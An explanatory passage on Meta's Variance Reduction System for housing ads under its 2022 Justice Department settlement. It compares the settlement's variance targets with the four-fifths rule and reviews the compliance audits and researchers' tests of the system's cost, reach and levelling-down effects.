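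| Limit on variance | First target | Coverage, January–April 2023 | Final target | Coverage, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets, for all ads with at least 300 impressions, is slightly lower. Meta met those too in both periods.

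Lower targets for smaller ads make sense because chance affects their results more. If a platform delivers 300 impressions at random to an evenly split audience, the variance for sex will exceed 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this happens about once in 700 ads. The settlement left out the smallest ads and allowed some exceptions, which kept Meta from failing because of chance, a problem the four-fifths rule handles poorly.

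The targets don't limit how skewed the exceptions can be. Facebook once delivered the lumber job ads with 90% of impressions going to men. If Meta delivered a housing ad that unevenly to an audience split equally between men and women, the variance would be 40%. Meta could still meet every target if such ads were rare enough.

### Is 10% stricter than four-fifths?

The 10% limit is considerably looser than the four-fifths rule. This table assumes two groups and calculates both measures from impressions:

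| Smaller or equal group's eligible ratio | Its delivery ratio | Variance | Its impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.00 |

All five ads are within the 10% limit, but only the first meets the four-fifths rule. In the last row, Meta shows the ad to nobody in a group that makes up a tenth of the audience. Meta could also show an ad to nobody in a group with a 5% share without breaching even the 5% limit.

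This happens because variance measures how many impressions are in the wrong place, while the impact ratio measures how much worse one group does than another. A small group can't account for many misplaced impressions. Variance is therefore a sensible choice for a regulator who wants to limit total skew, but a poor one for protecting minorities. The race measure makes this worse by combining everyone who is not Black, Hispanic or white into one group.

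An ad that satisfies the four-fifths rule also always satisfies the 10% limit when both use impressions. If two groups have eligible ratios of *e* and 1 − *e*, and the first has an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, then:

variance = 0.2 × *e* × (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × *e*)

This reaches a maximum of about 5.6% when *e* is about 53%, and adding more groups doesn't raise it. The 5% limit is therefore close to the four-fifths rule for an evenly split audience, but much more lenient when the skew is against a small group.

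Another difference is that the four-fifths rule applies to one selection process, whereas the settlement's standard applies to thousands of Meta ads together. A renter who never sees a particular ad cannot tell from a coverage figure whether that ad was one of the exceptions.

### How the VRS changes who sees an ad

After an ad has run for a while, the VRS measures its variance and starts to adjust Meta's bids in the auctions for users. It does this through a multiplier:

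total value = bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality

In the earlier auction example, the job ad lost to the shoe ad for Anna, 0.03 to 0.05, and won for Ben, 0.07 to 0.05. If the job ad was reaching too few women, a multiplier of 2.5 for Anna would raise its total value to 0.06, and she would see it. A multiplier of 0.5 for Ben would lower its total value to 0.04, and he would see the shoe ad instead. The VRS can reduce skew by making the ad win more auctions for one group, lose more for the other, or both.

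A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about the user. It does not receive the user's own sex or race. Meta trained it on past data to predict which adjustment would reduce variance for all groups. This design makes it somewhat harder to claim that Meta treats individuals differently by race, the claim that succeeded against New Haven in *Ricci*, but each adjustment is still meant to change the mix of groups.

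Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not tell advertisers the multiplier, the adjusted bids or the resulting change in cost.

### What the reviewer could check

The settlement entitled the reviewer, Guidehouse, to any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could resolve disputes over access. But data on individual users were not available, so Guidehouse recalculated coverage from Meta's totals for each ad. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's calculations but not the totals behind them.

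To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented a population of users and a set of housing ads, and asked Meta to process them. This exposed a difficulty with any sharp cut-off. Meta adds random noise to its estimates of each ad's racial mix, so that nobody can work out the estimated race of an individual. In the first review, Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times and compared the results with its own calculation, which left out the noise:

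| | Without noise | With noise, average of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Ads within the 5% limit | 54.2% | 32.9% |
| Ads within the 10% limit | 96.0% | 85.3% |

A small change in variance had a large effect on coverage because about 31% of the invented ads were within one percentage point of the 5% limit. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the runs, although its delivery had not changed.

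The noise made Meta's results look worse on average, so adding it is not an obvious way to cheat. Guidehouse later identified two situations where noise could raise coverage instead, such as when many ads are just over a limit, but concluded that neither affected its verdict. Errors in estimating race are more worrying because they can hide real skew.

Meta also estimated each ad's eligible audience from a sample, normally of about 6,000 users, though some samples were much smaller. Guidehouse calculated the most that small samples and missing data could have inflated coverage, and found that Meta had beaten the targets by more than that.

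These are careful checks of a calculation. They could not show how many different people each ad had reached or what advertisers had paid.

### Testing the system with real ads

Imana and colleagues tried to answer some of those questions by running the same ad with and without the VRS. Meta's rules require a housing label on real housing ads, so they couldn't leave it off one. They instead put the label on six ads unrelated to housing, including ones for golf and a hair product. Adding the label appeared to switch the system on.

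The researchers tested each of the six ads for skew by race and by sex, on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The two ads in a pair went to different audiences of the same make-up so that they would not bid against each other. Other advertisers may therefore have competed harder for one audience than the other, though random differences should tend to even out over 36 pairs.

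Meta's Variance Reduction System brought racial variance in ad delivery below 10% in all 18 tests that had exceeded that limit without it, and below 5% in 15 of them.

Ad delivery needed less correction by sex. Even without the VRS, 83% of the tests had a variance below 5%, just short of the 84.5% the settlement required at that limit. Six ads are too few to establish what Meta's coverage would have been without the system, and none was for housing. But high coverage alone doesn't show how much the VRS achieved, and neither Guidehouse report includes a comparison with the system off.

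The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS. This makes the evaluation partly circular, since those ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, the estimates are also close to the make-up of the accounts that Meta matched to the researchers' lists, which is separate evidence for them.

### Fewer people for the same money

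With the VRS on, the average ad reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%. A landlord whose $20 ad would have reached 1,000 people would reach about 900 instead, and would see only a slightly worse result without knowing why.

Meta could argue that fairer delivery naturally costs somewhat more. If women are more expensive to reach than men, an advertiser who wants a balanced audience has to pay for it. The settlement did not say who should bear the extra cost, and Meta's design puts it on advertisers. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it calculates total value or sets prices for these ads.

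### Weaker results for jobs and credit

Meta extended the VRS to jobs and credit voluntarily, and it has no agreed coverage targets there. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again under each label, on three audiences:

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No label, VRS off | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When 42% of the eligible audience was Black, the job and credit versions had a variance of at least 13%. Their impact ratio for white users was between about 0.48 and 0.59, so they fail both the 10% limit and the four-fifths rule. The housing version's ratio was at least 0.92.

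This comparison used only one ad, so it does not show how Meta delivers job and credit ads in general, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference. Meta used the same framework for all three labels, but the ad came within the 10% limit only under the label where a court could enforce it.

### Meeting the target without reaching more people

The settlement's supporters hoped it would give more people access to housing ads. Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could meet the targets without increasing access.

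If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions. If their eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. But if the audience contains equal numbers of men and women, the women's impact ratio, counted in people, is 0.01. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, as the four-fifths rule would. They do not show that Meta met its targets by repetition, and the reviewer had no reach figures to check this.

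Every ad counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The final target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit, and it could be met even if those were the largest ads. In the researchers' sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the 1.3 billion impressions.

At the 5% limit, the permitted exceptions could account for 90% of impressions. These figures assume that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and they describe what the targets allow, not what Meta did. Guidehouse already received the number of impressions for each ad, so it could have reported whether the exceptions were unusually large. The researchers also propose separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers. Another solution would be to measure the share of impressions that come from compliant ads instead of the share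 of ads that comply.

**Levelling down** means making groups equal by taking something from the better-off group without giving anything to the other. Suppose an ad reaches 700 white and 300 Black people in an evenly split audience. If the platform cuts the number of white people it reaches to 300, the variance falls from 20% to zero, but no additional Black person sees the ad.

Levelling down seems to have happened in some of the real tests. The researchers examined the six pairs of hair product ads closely, three testing race and three testing sex. In four pairs, both groups saw less of the ad when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure dropped substantially and the other's did not rise to match. Because the ad was for a product associated with Black women, Meta's system was taking impressions from Black users and women, who would normally be the groups of concern in a housing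 case. The tests show that levelling down can occur, but not how often it harms people looking for a home.

The four-fifths rule has the same weakness. In the invented example, the cut raises the impact ratio from 0.43 to 1.00. To catch levelling down, an auditor also needs to check how many people in each group see the ad, and ideally how many would have seen it with the system off.

### Splitting the budget

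A simpler method did better in the researchers' tests. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

This is good evidence that balanced delivery does not require the VRS's extra cost. It does not show that splitting the budget would meet the settlement's targets, because equal spending may not buy equal exposure. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 among men and $15 among women, a $20 budget split equally buys 1,000 impressions for men and about 667 for women. If the audience is half men and half women, the variance is 10%. Spending $8 on men and $12 on women would buy 800 impressions for each group. Meta would need to adjust the split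 as prices changed, but an advertiser could still understand what Meta was doing.

Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules for housing, job and finance ads bar them from choosing an audience by sex, and few know the race of the people they want to reach. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes for the VRS.

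Placing individual users in separate campaigns by race and sex would be more transparent than the VRS, but it would also expose Meta to more legal risk. It is much closer to an explicit classification than adjusting bids through a model that never receives either characteristic. A court might accept it as a remedy for proven discrimination, but no court had found that Meta discriminated.

The researchers also raise the possibility of letting users turn off Meta's predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit ads. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) likewise recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see. This would address the worry that Meta mistakes past clicks for current interest, but it would not guarantee a balanced audience, because some groups might use the setting more than others.

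### After oversight was due to end

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the VRS continued after 27 June 2026. The department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, dates from January 2025 and lists five reviews, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Austin promised in December 2023 that Meta would post further reports on its own page, but that page had no later entry as of July 2026.

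Meta's restrictions on targeting survived. A month after oversight was due to end, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) described new settings for housing, job and finance ads that still relied on the special categories. But Meta has required US advertisers to use such categories since December 2019, three years before it launched the VRS, so their continued use is weak evidence that the VRS is still running.

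The new settings concern Advantage+ Audience, Meta's automated tool for finding an audience. From 29 July 2026, it is on by default for new campaigns in these categories if the advertiser leaves the audience broad. Advertisers who narrow the audience must choose whether to use it. This could affect any future measurement of variance, which compares only the eligible audience with the people who see the ad. If Meta treated an automatically chosen audience as the eligible one, the measurement would miss any skew in that choice. The 2022 settlement dealt with a similar problem separately, by ending Special Ad Audience for housing ads.

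Anyone with a suitable voter file could rerun Imana and colleagues' labelled and unlabelled ads without waiting for an announcement. The 36 pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440.
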